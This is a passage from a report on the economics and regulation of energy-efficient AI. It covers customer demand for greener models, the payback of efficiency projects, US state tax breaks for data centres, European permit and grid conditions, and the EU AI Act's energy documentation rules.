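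The amounts at stake are also small for many buyers. If the insurer's chatbot gives a million short answers a day at 0.3 Wh each, it causes about 44 tonnes of CO2 a year on a grid that emits 0.4 kg per kWh. If the insurer can cut emissions elsewhere for $100 a tonne, it should pay at most about $4,400 a year extra for a chatbot with no emissions. Negotiating a special clause in one contract could cost more than that in legal fees, though a standard clause shared by many buyers would spread the cost. Heavy users of coding agents or AI video have more to gain from asking for lower emissions. Public bodies are a separate case because they can write environmental criteria into their purchasing rules.

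Gartner forecasts that more large companies will include sustainability in their formal software requirements. If they do, customers' interest in sustainability could become a condition of sale, but the forecast is not evidence that buyers already require it.

### Is the demand missing, or just hidden?

Practitioners may be right that customers do not ask for sustainable AI, but customers have had little chance to do so. Most providers do not publish the figures buyers need to compare products on sustainability. Patkar and colleagues note that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already let users switch models, but describe the options by performance and cost, not energy use. Users cannot choose a model for its efficiency if they are not told which models are efficient.

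The experiment by Klesel and Messer is the best evidence that this hides some demand. More than a third of participants gave up two stars of performance once they could see an energy grade. A common scale seems to help with other electronic products too. *Consumers' willingness to pay for sustainable mobile phones* found that, in a simulated market, a traffic-light eco-score with several levels raised what people said they would pay for greener phones. The A and B grades were especially popular.

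Two findings are evidence against a large hidden demand for sustainable AI. The German and Japanese participants could compare energy use and still gave it little weight. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants could see the estimated savings but had to wait longer for the greener option, and most preferred the default. Klesel and Messer expect their label to have a weaker effect in real use, noting that showing households how their energy use compares with their neighbours' typically cuts consumption by only 2%.

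Better information would therefore probably reveal moderate demand for greener options that feel almost as good, such as a slightly weaker model for an easy question or a cleaner region that adds a fraction of a second of delay. It probably wouldn't persuade many people to accept slow answers, or a worse model for work that matters to them. Because demanding requests use most of the energy, users' choices are likely to cut emissions by less than the number of people choosing the green option would suggest.

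The question is more open for organisations. Better data could change their choices more than those of individual users, because organisations have reporting duties and staff who can compare offers. But they have little reason to act while AI is a small part of their footprint.

The experiments cannot settle how large the demand is, because none of them asked participants to spend their own money and most lasted a single session. The registration for *Perceptions of AI and the Environment* describes another planned trial, which will tell some of its 1,400 participants how much energy different AI tasks use and test whether this affects their use of AI tools. A large chatbot company could measure demand more quickly by showing energy labels to a random half of its users for several months, then counting how many switched models, how many prompts they sent and how many cancelled.

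## Who pays for the work inside a company?

Few customers will pay extra for sustainable AI, so a company usually has to fund the work itself. Practices that save compute can repay their cost by lowering the compute bill, but only if the original bill is large. Measuring emissions or buying cleaner power brings in no money, so someone has to approve the spending for another reason.

### What the work costs

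Staff time is usually the largest cost. TurinTech sells software for optimising AI code, and its online calculator, *How much could Artemis save your business?*, uses a default cost of £180,000 a year for an engineer, which the company calls illustrative. An engineer who costs $180,000 and works 250 days a year costs $720 a day, or $60,000 for four months.

| Item | Cost | Does it usually pay for itself? |
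|---|---|---|
| Measuring energy and emissions | Staff time, since much of the software is free | No, unless it exposes waste |
| Testing a smaller or compressed model | A little chip time and days or weeks of staff time | Yes, if the model handles many requests |
| New hardware | The purchase price | Rarely, through electricity savings alone |
| Cleaner power | A higher price for electricity or chip rental | No |

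The University of Cambridge's free Green Algorithms Calculator estimates the energy use and carbon footprint of any computing task, according to the OECD's *Green Algorithms Calculator*. Direct measurement takes more effort. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that reading a processor's energy use on Linux typically requires full administrator rights, which an engineer may have to request. Counting a model's parameters is not a safe substitute for measurement, since the researchers found that this count can be unrelated to energy efficiency.

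Compressing a model takes little computing. *Efficient LLMs with AMP* (2025) describes a way to prune a language model by removing the parts that contribute least. The whole process took about four hours on one consumer graphics card and cut running costs by up to 17%. Checking that the smaller model still answers a company's own questions well is likely to take far longer.

Energy-efficient hardware can be a poor investment if its only benefit is a lower electricity bill. *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (2025) compared two small computers that can run language models, the Raspberry Pi 5 and Nvidia's more expensive but more energy-efficient Orin. Even if it ran continuously, the Orin would take nearly 15 years to recover its extra cost through electricity savings, or half that if the electricity price doubled. The calculation leaves out speed, so a company that needs faster answers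 might still have a good reason to buy the Orin.

Software that sends jobs to the most energy-efficient machines has the same problem. *Energy-Optimized Scheduling for AIoT Workloads Using TOPSIS* (2025) estimates that one such system would save 10.7 MWh a year on a research-sized cluster. That saving would be worth $1,380, or up to $2,047 with the sale of carbon credits, which is less than three days of an engineer's time would cost.

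Cleaner power does not pay for itself, but the extra cost can be small. A team that spends $500,000 a year renting chips at $2.50 an hour uses about 240,000 kWh, if each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.2 kW. A premium of one cent per kWh would cost that team $2,400 a year, and a team that spends $20,000 would pay $96. But most renters cannot buy their own electricity and have to choose a cleaner region instead. If chips there cost 2% more, the larger team would pay an extra $10,000 a year.

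### When a project pays back

Suppose a team spends $60,000 on a project that cuts its compute by 30%. The payback period is the cost of the project divided by the yearly saving. Return on investment (ROI) is the saving minus the cost, divided by the cost.

| Yearly compute bill | Yearly saving | Payback period | ROI after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $150,000 | 4.8 months | 150% |
| $200,000 | $60,000 | 12 months | 0% |
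| $20,000 | $6,000 | 10 years | −90% |

The smaller team will probably replace the model long before the ten-year payback period ends. If it does so after 18 months, it will have recovered only $9,000. Even if chip rents fell by 40%, cutting the larger team's saving to $90,000 a year, that team's project would still pay back in eight months.

Measuring and reporting emissions does not directly save either team money. If a yearly report costs $10,000 in staff time, that is 2% of the larger team's $500,000 compute bill and half of the smaller team's $20,000 bill.

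Whether optimising a model saves money depends on the number of requests as well as the size of the bill. *Impact of ML Optimization Tactics on Greener Pre-Trained ML Models* (González Álvarez, Castaño and colleagues, 2024) tested four optimisation techniques on 42 image-classification models. The best one, a form of quantisation, cut the cost of classifying an image from €0.000124 to €0.00003 and nearly doubled the speed. But every technique lost money over the 100 images in the test, and quantisation would need an estimated 1.26 million images to break even.

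That threshold is probably too high for computing costs alone, because it seems to count the cost of running the optimised model twice. The researchers put the cost of optimisation at about €80, which a saving of €0.000094 per image would recover after roughly 850,000 images. But they left out wages, and one engineer's day at €700 would add more than seven million images to the threshold. A busy online service might process that many in a week, while a small firm might never do so.

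Using less chip time does not always lower a company's bill. A company that has reserved a chip for a year pays the same whether the chip is busy or idle, so a faster model saves it no money until the contract ends, unless the company has other work for the chip.

### How the work wins a budget

ROI tools show this arithmetic to the people who approve spending. De Martino and colleagues mention the GAISSA ROI Analyzer, which estimates the cost savings and payback period of making a model more efficient. It comes from GAISSA, a research project at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona that aimed to help engineers build "green AI-based systems" and ran on a public grant until September 2025.

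GAISSA has since become a commercial product sold on cost and speed, and its slogan is now "Run AI faster. Spend less." GAISSA's *Make your AI faster and cheaper* advertises a 60% lower estimated chip cost per response for Phi-3.5 Mini, a small language model. The estimate is based on the chip handling 2.5 times as many requests per second at the same hourly price, so it assumes there are enough requests to keep the chip busy. The company is also building a dashboard to track what customers spend on AI and what they might earn from it. A tool that began as green research has a better chance of getting a budget when its makers sell it without mentioning the environment.

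Some companies already employ staff to find such savings through FinOps, a practice in which finance and engineering teams manage cloud spending together. The FinOps Foundation's *Effect of Optimization on AI Forecasting* explains how to estimate an AI application's cost from its type, the number of tokens it is likely to process and the services it needs, and identifies possible savings at each step. A team that does this before building the application can switch to a smaller model while the change still costs little.

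Emissions measurement has no such sponsor. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for companies, acknowledges that Green AI does not always bring immediate financial value, and instead cites regulation, reputation and medium-term costs as reasons to adopt it. These may be good reasons, but a manager cannot easily include them in a payback calculation.

A company can choose to build a new feature over efficiency work even when the efficiency work is profitable. The saving can never exceed the compute bill, while the earnings from a successful feature have no such limit. If the same four months of engineering could produce a feature expected to earn $300,000 a year, a manager would reasonably choose it over a saving of $150,000. The company could do both by hiring another engineer, but good engineers are scarce and every project needs managers' attention.

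### Small firms and charities

A small organisation that could save $6,000 a year cannot justify a $60,000 project, but it can pay for about eight days of an engineer's time at $720 a day and recover the money within a year. That may be enough time to try a smaller model, shorten prompts and cache common answers.

Ali and colleagues cite earlier research showing that non-profit organisations have small IT budgets and that funders prefer projects with low overheads, which makes it hard to pay even for basic IT systems and their upkeep. A donor who pays for flood relief may see eight days spent on model efficiency as overhead to avoid, even if the work would save money later.

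### Lack of money or low priority?

KPMG's *Sustainable AI is the new performance frontier* reports that 57% of 350 executives surveyed in September 2025 named budget constraints as a barrier to making sustainability part of their AI strategy. The next most common barriers were poor data (45%), difficulty measuring environmental impact (43%) and lack of skilled staff (36%).

About nine in ten executives in KPMG's survey said that sustainability was a key criterion when they chose AI partners, yet only 18% of their companies had measurable sustainability goals for AI. KPMG sells advice on sustainable AI, and the executives may have given answers that made their companies look good.

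The survey's figures on returns are hard to interpret because KPMG does not define ROI. In the survey, 70% of the executives estimated that making AI more sustainable had returned between 0% and 10% over the previous year, 12% reported more and 7% reported a loss. If ROI means profit after recovering the full cost, as in the table above, a 5% return within a year is respectable. If it means the yearly saving as a share of the cost, a 5% return implies a 20-year payback, and most finance departments would turn the project down.

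Other evidence suggests that priorities matter more than money in large companies. In a KPMG survey of chief executives, almost seven in ten planned to spend 10–20% of their budgets on AI over the next 12 months. A manager at a large consultancy told Sampatsing and colleagues that the company had allocated much of its AI budget without considering AI's environmental footprint.

Only one of the 11 interviewees complained of having no budget, and that person worked for a bank with at least 10,000 employees. None of the three founders of firms with ten or fewer staff made this complaint. The sample is tiny, but a bank of that size could find the money for a modest project if its managers wanted one. At another bank, the head of sustainable IT said "we have been more on the opportunity side", meaning the bank had looked for productivity gains first.

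Ali and colleagues began with separate categories for "financial constraints" and "business case challenges" in their interviews with charities and similar organisations, but merged them because they had trouble telling the two apart. When an organisation says it has no money for a project, it often means that the case for the project was not strong enough to get funding.

Lack of funds is therefore a barrier for small organisations facing large projects, and for emissions work that a donor or manager sees only as overhead. But it is a weak explanation when a company with a large compute bill passes up a project that would pay for itself within months.

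### Green bonds and loans

Outside investors fund sustainability, but most of their money goes to buildings and power. A company that sells a green bond promises to spend the proceeds on particular kinds of environmental project. Equinix, a large data-centre operator, has sold green bonds since 2020, including S$500 million in Singapore in March 2025, to fund projects such as efficient buildings and renewable energy. A software team that wants four months to test a smaller model has no building to finance, and it usually works for one of the operator's customers, not for the operator.

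A borrower can spend a sustainability-linked loan on anything, but the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets agreed environmental targets. In 2021 AirTrunk, an Australian data-centre operator, tied a loan of A$2.1 billion to its power usage effectiveness (PUE). On a loan of $1 billion, a rate cut of 0.05 percentage points would save the borrower $500,000 a year, enough to pay for some cooling improvements. The saving goes to the operator, which does not choose the models its tenants run.

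A PUE target can penalise a data centre operator when its tenants use more efficient models. Suppose the computers in a data centre use 1,000 MWh and cooling and other overhead use 200 MWh, for a PUE of 1.2. If more efficient models halve the computers' electricity use but the overhead falls only to 140 MWh, because some equipment runs regardless, the PUE rises to 1.28. Total electricity use has fallen by 47%, but the operator may miss its target and pay more interest on a loan tied to PUE. A loan tied to total emissions would avoid this problem, but a fast-growing operator would be unlikely to accept one.

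### Shareholder pressure

Shareholders can also press companies to act by voting on resolutions at annual meetings. In May 2026, As You Sow's *Investor Concerns Mount As Big Tech's AI Power Race Threatens Credibility* (2026) announced proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. As You Sow, an American shareholder group, filed them with two religious investors and Trillium Asset Management. Each proposal asked the company to report on how it would meet its climate commitments despite the growing energy demand of AI and data centres. According to Insurance Journal (2026), all three companies recommended voting against the proposals, arguing that they already disclosed enough.

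The proposals won little support. At Alphabet, 7.35% of votes were in favour, according to *Enhanced Disclosure of Climate Transition Plans*, a page from the international investor network PRI. An earlier Alphabet proposal on climate plans for data centres won 8.21%, according to PRI's *Disclose Climate Transition Plan for Data Centers at Google Inc*. Meta's shareholders rejected all ten proposals from fellow investors, and the climate proposal received no more than about 7%, according to preliminary results in Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026).

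These percentages understate support among ordinary shareholders, because the founders of both companies hold special shares that give them more than half of the votes. If Alphabet's founders voted against, about 15% of the remaining votes were in favour. That is still a small minority, and support for such causes has been falling. GeekWire (2025) reports that a proposal on Amazon's plastic packaging received 49% of the vote in 2022 and 13.5% in 2025. A 2025 proposal on cutting Amazon's carbon emissions received 14%, though one on the climate impact of its data centres did better.

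Even a successful resolution would have had little direct effect on the teams that choose models. The filers mainly objected that the companies had not ruled out new fossil-fuel power for data centres, and a report on meeting climate goals could cover only power contracts. Such a report could still help engineers indirectly if a company concluded it had to limit its computing to keep its promises.

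Companies can also respond to that conflict by changing their climate goals. *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Meta was reconsidering its goal in November 2026, six months after its shareholders voted down the request, because AI had sharply raised its emissions. If Meta weakens the goal, its engineers will lose one of the few arguments they have for funding work that cuts emissions but doesn't save money.

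## Do government subsidies, tax breaks and permits favour efficient AI?

In a survey by De Martino and colleagues, practitioners named a lack of government incentives more often than any other obstacle. Governments spend billions on AI every year, but most of the money goes to the companies that build and equip data centres, and those companies get more when they buy more equipment. An engineer who makes a model smaller gets nothing, so the complaint is fair from the engineer's position.

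### How a data-centre tax break works

Most American states charge sales tax, often at around 6%, and most exempt data centres' servers, cooling equipment and generators. At that rate, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million, and it can often save again when it replaces them a few years later. Miller (2026), in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a set of slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counts 37 states with incentives designed for data centres, all of which include a sales tax exemption. In 32 of them, a centre must cost more than a minimum of between $5 million and $500 million. In 17, it must create between five and 50 jobs.

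These conditions favour larger projects. A company that serves its customers with half the chips gets half the tax saving, and a small project may not qualify at all.

Eleven states also exempt the electricity that data centres use. The 1 GW centre that Epoch AI modelled would spend about $590 million a year on power, so a 6% exemption would save its owner about $35 million a year. The same exemption is worth about half a cent an hour to someone renting a single chip at $2.50 an hour.

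The tax exemption for data-centre equipment probably lowers the price of compute by more than a fairly high carbon price would raise it. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that repeal could raise data-centre costs by more than 7%. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would add about 3% to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's centre on a grid that emits 0.4 kg of CO2 per kWh. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the first describes new projects and the second a year's total costs.

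Some tax specialists object to calling sales tax exemptions for data centres a subsidy. National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, and rightly so, and that data centres get the same treatment. The usual reason is that a tax on machines is passed on in the price of what they produce, which the state may then tax again. This is a reasonable argument for exempting equipment in general, but it fits less well where a state exempts only centres above a minimum size, since a small firm that buys one server may still pay the tax.

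### What the exemptions cost

The exemptions usually have no upper limit, so their cost has risen with the AI boom. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press. The *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) from VEDP, the state's economic development agency, puts the latest figure at $1.94 billion, on $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software.

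Texas raised its estimate of the revenue it would lose to its data centre tax exemption in fiscal 2025 from $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticises business subsidies. In *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, Cobler and Mahajan (2026) expect the exemption to become the most expensive of its kind in the country.

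Official figures can differ. Georgia's auditors put the cost of its exemption at $474 million in fiscal 2025, while the governor's budget office found that data-centre subsidies had passed $1 billion that year and would nearly triple by 2027, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026). Another 14 states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, News From The States reports.

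### Which states ask for efficiency in return

A few states attach environmental conditions to data centre subsidies. Illinois requires subsidised centres to become carbon neutral within two years of opening, according to NAIOP, a commercial property association. Spotlight PA (2025) reports that Michigan's conditions cover clean energy, efficiency and the use of municipal water. Minnesota requires a green building certificate within three years of opening, according to Green Building Initiative's *Minnesota reinforces commitment to sustainable data center growth* (2025). The organisation issues one of the accepted certificates, so it has an interest in praising the law.

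Virginia's legislators have considered stricter proposals. One bill, summarised in VPAP's *HB116*, would have limited the exemption to operators that had a PUE of 1.2 or lower and bought carbon-free renewable energy. Operators that shared a building with other businesses could instead have shown that the building was among the most efficient 15% of similar recent buildings. JLARC, the state's legislative auditor, suggested the option of requiring certification to an environmental management standard such as ISO 14001. Companies certified to that standard must have a system for managing their environmental effects, but it doesn't limit their emissions.

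All these conditions apply to the building, its cooling or its power supply. An operator with a PUE of 1.15 and a contract for renewable power could meet the terms of HB116 while its tenants sent every trivial question to the largest model available. A state would struggle to write a rule about that into a tax exemption, because the operator seldom knows what its tenants compute. As a result, the conditions miss the practices that save the most compute.

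PUE limits may also have little effect on the newest data centres. Epoch AI's model data centre, with a PUE of 1.14, would already meet a limit of 1.2. Such a limit would have more effect on older and smaller centres.

Governments also need to check that companies meet the conditions. By July 2026, Texas had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres that had qualified for its sales tax exemption, and had found six of them out of compliance (Cobler, 2026, *Texas' multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*). A state that struggles to check investment and job numbers would probably find energy data even harder to check.

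### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The politics of these exemptions changed quickly. CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026), from a Washington research group that favours repeal, counts at least 25 states where legislators introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict the subsidies. Eight states passed such bills, and only Maine repealed every subsidy. The other changes varied widely:

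- Minnesota rolled back its exemption for electricity in June 2025 and introduced a yearly fee based on each centre's forecast peak demand. It also expanded its exemption for equipment.
- Arizona will accept no new applications between July 2026 and June 2029, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. The governor had wanted to end the exemption completely.
- The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes. A governor can lift a pause as easily as impose it.
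- Virginia kept its exemption and adopted the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use, as Taylor (2026), in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*, reports.
- Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke the state's exemption, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026), but this did not make it law.
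- The governor of Texas promised to work with legislators on repeal in 2027.

Few of these changes reward efficiency. Repeal makes all equipment more expensive, whether efficient or not. Virginia's electricity tax comes closer, because an operator that uses less power pays less tax. But the tax doesn't depend on how the power was generated, so it gives operators no reason to choose a cleaner supply.

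Washington State's tax reform may have discouraged efficiency. Legislators ended a tax break on equipment and labour for refurbishing existing data centres but kept the one for new facilities (GeekWire, 2026). Newer chips are more energy efficient, so putting new servers into an old building can sharply cut the power needed for the same work. In December the governor, Bob Ferguson, proposed ending the remaining exemption too, so that servers would be taxed in both old and new buildings. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Ferguson expects to raise more than $25 million a year, and that operators would also have to pay for the power infrastructure they need and contribute to the state's clean energy goals. The legislature has yet to vote on the plan.

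The governor of Illinois paused the state's tax exemption for data centres from July 2026 and asked legislators to write rules on electricity bills, water and clean air, but negotiators have so far failed to agree on new conditions. *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026) reports that talks broke down in the autumn session, and *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) describes a short January session as the last chance to pass the bill.

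Operators say such reversals put them off. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told E&E News that changing the rules midstream "significantly impacts the viability of that marketplace". This objection applies more strongly to sudden repeal than to conditions that a state announces years ahead.

### Would the data centres have come anyway?

A subsidy has additionality if it causes something that would not have happened without it. Good Jobs First's *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies* calls incentives wasteful "if they pay a company to do what it would do anyway".

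In *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, written for Georgia's state auditors, Justice and Shepherd (2025) estimated that 70% of data-centre construction would have happened without the state's tax exemption for data centres, according to WABE's *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*. If the exemption was spread evenly across projects, about $330 million of the $474 million that Georgia gave up went to companies that would have built there anyway.

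Virginia's legislative auditors had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019, when they estimated that only about 10% of the investment would have come without the exemption. The difference greatly affects the cost. A state that waives a 6% tax on equipment gives up about $6.70 for each $100 of investment it attracts if the exemption causes 90% of the purchases, and $20 if it causes 30%.

Both estimates rest on assumptions, because nobody can observe where a company would have built under a different tax code. Estimates of the benefits are uncertain too. Georgia's auditors corrected theirs three weeks after publication, reducing the number of jobs and the economic value to less than a third of the original figures (GPB, 2026).

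A tax exemption's effect on the climate depends on whether the data centres it attracts would otherwise have been built elsewhere. An exemption that attracts many data centres is good value for a state that wants them, but it may only have moved them from a neighbouring state, in which case the effect on emissions depends on which state has the cleaner grid. An exemption that attracts none wastes public money but has little effect on the climate. Exemptions do the most harm to the climate when they make compute cheap enough that companies build data centres they would not have built anywhere.

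Environmental conditions also need to be tested for additionality, meaning that they require more than normal practice. If a state demands a PUE that the operator was going to achieve anyway, its incentive has paid for no extra improvement. If it demands more, some operators will go to a state with weaker conditions. *Avoiding the AI Race-to-the-Bottom*, a 2026 paper for a conference of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, therefore proposes that states adopt shared model legislation that ties incentives to standards for energy, water and carbon, with enforcement and a bonus for exceptional performance.

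### Public money for computing

European governments more often pay for the computers directly. The EU and its member states have committed about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 to supercomputers and "AI factories", which give researchers and companies access to chips, data and technical help. The machines can be very efficient. JUPITER, a €500 million supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, runs on renewable electricity, and in 2024 its test module led the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency.

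Efficient machines can still be used wastefully. Start-ups and small firms can use the AI factories free of charge, so they have no compute bill to reduce. A fixed allocation of chip hours still gives them a reason to avoid waste, because a team that trains its model in half the time can use the remaining hours for another experiment. It will probably do so, and the public then gets more research for the same electricity but no cut in emissions.

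Public funders could go further by asking applicants to report the energy their projects use, or by allocating energy instead of chip hours. A team with an energy budget would benefit from limiting a chip's power, although doing so costs a commercial renter more than it saves.

### Grants for efficiency itself

Some programmes pay for efficient AI, but on a much smaller scale than tax breaks for data centres. France set aside €40 million from its France 2030 investment plan for demonstration projects in "frugal AI", in which local authorities and their partners use AI for environmental purposes while limiting the resources it consumes. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres is worth more than €40 million every ten days. A French standard-setting document from 2024 adds a stricter test of frugality, which is whether a project needs AI at all or could use a less demanding method.

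Germany's research ministry ran a contest to design chips that detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in recordings of patients' hearts. Entries had to reach a minimum accuracy, and the ministry then compared how little energy they used. Because the judges can measure the result before choosing a winner, the ministry avoids paying for savings that are only promised. Such contests work best for narrow tasks with clear right answers, so they suit general chatbots less well.

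Singapore supports efficiency mainly in buildings and equipment. In 2024 it extended its Energy Efficiency Grant to data centres, letting small firms claim up to 70% of the cost of approved equipment, capped at S$30,000 in the basic tier. This helps a firm replace an old cooling unit but matters little to a large operator, for which permission to build is worth far more.

The economic case for such grants is that companies left to themselves will do less research than would be worthwhile for society. If a company invents and publishes a better way to compress models, its competitors can use it too, so the inventor receives only part of the benefit. This argument is strong for open research, measurement tools and early experiments, but weak for equipment, because the benefits of a company's new servers go mostly to the company and its customers.

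GAISSA began as research funded by a public grant and now sells its tools commercially. If the state subsidised those tools, it could end up paying customers to buy something that already saves them money.

The case against subsidies is that they can make compute cheaper and so increase its use, which is known as the rebound effect. A grant for smaller models and a tax break for servers both have this drawback, but only the grant reduces the energy needed for each task. A subsidy for the extra cost of clean power would leave the price of compute roughly unchanged, so it would avoid most of the rebound, provided that it led to new clean generation.

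### Permits and grid connections

A government can also influence operators by attaching conditions to permits and grid connections. An operator earns nothing without these, so it will accept conditions that it would not meet for a small grant.

The Netherlands requires new data centres to have a PUE of 1.2 or less (Mereu, 2026, *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*). The European Commission is considering a looser design limit of 1.3 for new centres across the EU. The Dutch limit affects every new centre, because operators cannot avoid it by giving up a tax break. However, it restricts only overhead, not the electricity the computers use. With a 100 MW grid connection, an operator can run about 71 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.4 and about 83 MW at 1.2, so in a power shortage the rule may lead to more computing without reducing electricity use.

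Singapore makes data centre operators compete for permission to build. After restricting new data centres for several years, it awarded about 80 MW of capacity to four applicants in 2023 and required a PUE of 1.3 or better. Competition gives applicants a reason to offer more than the minimum, which makes the scheme more likely to produce improvements that would not have happened otherwise.

Ireland's conditions concern the power supply. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and in December 2025 the energy regulator decided that new ones must provide generation or storage to match their demand. This protects the grid, but operators may use gas generators. After a transition period, new data centres must also cover at least 80% of their yearly use with additional renewable generation in Ireland. Operators therefore cannot meet this requirement by buying certificates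 from existing wind farms, which would be the cheapest option.

American regulators have concentrated on who pays for the grid. *Avoiding the AI Race-to-the-Bottom* reports that utilities in 34 states had created 65 special tariffs for very large customers by the end of 2025. Before such tariffs, other customers often paid for the new lines. The paper cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, of 130 projects in seven states that connected data centres to high-voltage lines. In more than 95% of them, other customers paid the whole connection cost. Each connection costs between $25 million and $100 million, so this was a hidden subsidy for using a lot of power. Operators that have to pay for their own connections have a reason to ask for smaller ones.

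Electricity tariffs can weaken the incentive to save energy. Data centres served by AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the energy they subscribe to, even if they use less. If a centre subscribes to 100 units and more efficient software cuts its use from 90 to 80, it still pays for 85, and cutting use further to 70 saves nothing more. The rule protects households from paying for power lines built for demand that never arrives, and it encourages operators to request a realistic amount at the start.

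A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires very large electricity users to take part in a programme to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. Spotlight PA reports that while legislators were debating new grid rules, a group representing power-plant owners warned that provisions letting regulators order data centres to switch to backup generators might be making developers hesitate. Such a rule helps prevent blackouts but can raise emissions for a few hours, because many backup generators burn diesel.

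### Why local opposition shapes the conditions

Many of these conditions result from pressure by residents. The monitoring organisation Data Center Watch had identified 142 activist groups in 24 states by early 2025. Homeowners' complaints have pushed legislators from both parties to reconsider the tax breaks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break*. Arizona's pause followed public resistance to proposed projects (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). In Pennsylvania, one supporter of repeal said his home county alone had proposals for 16 data centres.

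Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, noise and pressure on water supplies, and the resulting rules address those problems first. Legislators in 18 states introduced at least 30 bills in 2026 to protect other electricity customers from data centres' costs. How much data centres have raised electricity bills is still disputed. The independent monitor of the mid-Atlantic power market attributed to data centres 63% of a near-tenfold rise in the price of reserve capacity. However, a consultancy's 2026 analysis found that rates rose less in Texas and Virginia, where demand from data centres grew most, than in California and New York.

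Carbon emissions draw less local pressure because their harm is spread across the world. A rule that makes an operator pay for its own gas plant can satisfy neighbours worried about their bills and still raise emissions. European officials can press harder on carbon because the EU already has binding climate targets. In June 2026 the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, said that AI companies were welcome only if they committed to the EU's climate goals (Stan, 2026, *EU tells Big Tech*). The companies would have to support clean power and reuse waste heat.

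## What energy information does the law require AI companies and data centres to disclose?

A disclosure duty, a legal obligation to report specified facts to an authority or the public, can apply to a whole industry, whereas the conditions of a tax break or permit bind only the operators that want one. The main disclosure duties relevant to AI's energy use apply to a model, a data centre or a whole company. None of them requires a provider to tell the public or its customers how much energy a model uses.

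| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who sees it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Known or estimated energy use of the model | EU and national regulators, on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, waste heat and renewable supply at each site | Regulators; the public sees totals and, from August 2027, a label for each site | Each member state decides |
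| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Companies with over 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Energy use and emissions of the whole company | Everyone | Each member state decides |
| California's SB 253 | Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | Emissions of the whole company | Everyone | $500,000 a year |
| Japan's Energy Conservation Act | Companies that use energy equivalent to at least 1,500 kilolitres of crude oil a year | Energy use, and PUE for data-centre operators | The ministry | ¥500,000 for not reporting |
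| UN AI Environmental Transparency Initiative | AI companies that choose to | Carbon, water and land footprints | Everyone | None |

### Models: the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to keep technical documentation on each new model. Under Annex XI, this must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A developer that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept the energy requirement, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

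The Act does not say whether "energy consumption" means training, inference or both. The term appears in Annex XI in a list about how the developer built the model, straight after the compute used for training, so training is the natural reading. But Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for identifying the riskiest models, refers explicitly to energy consumption "for the training", so the drafters may have meant something broader in Annex XI.

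The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act published in July 2025, mostly applies the energy requirement to training. Its documentation form covers training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, it covers only the amount of computation a test task takes, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and converting that into energy requires knowing how efficiently the developer's chips run. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must still comply with the Act, but they can choose how to demonstrate compliance.

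Because developers may estimate their energy use, the figure they report can depend heavily on their assumptions. For example, a developer might know only that training took 10^25 calculations, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". An H100 chip can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second. If the chips averaged 35% of that maximum, training took about 7.9 million chip-hours, or 9.5 GWh at the 1.2 kWh an hour assumed earlier. If they averaged 50%, it took 6.7 GWh. The Act lets the Commission set a common method, and without one, two developers' estimates are not comparable.

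The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities can request the documentation but must keep it confidential. Annex XII, which lists what developers must tell companies that build the models into their own products, does not include energy. The insurer with the chatbot therefore has no right under the Act to the energy figure that its provider has had to document.

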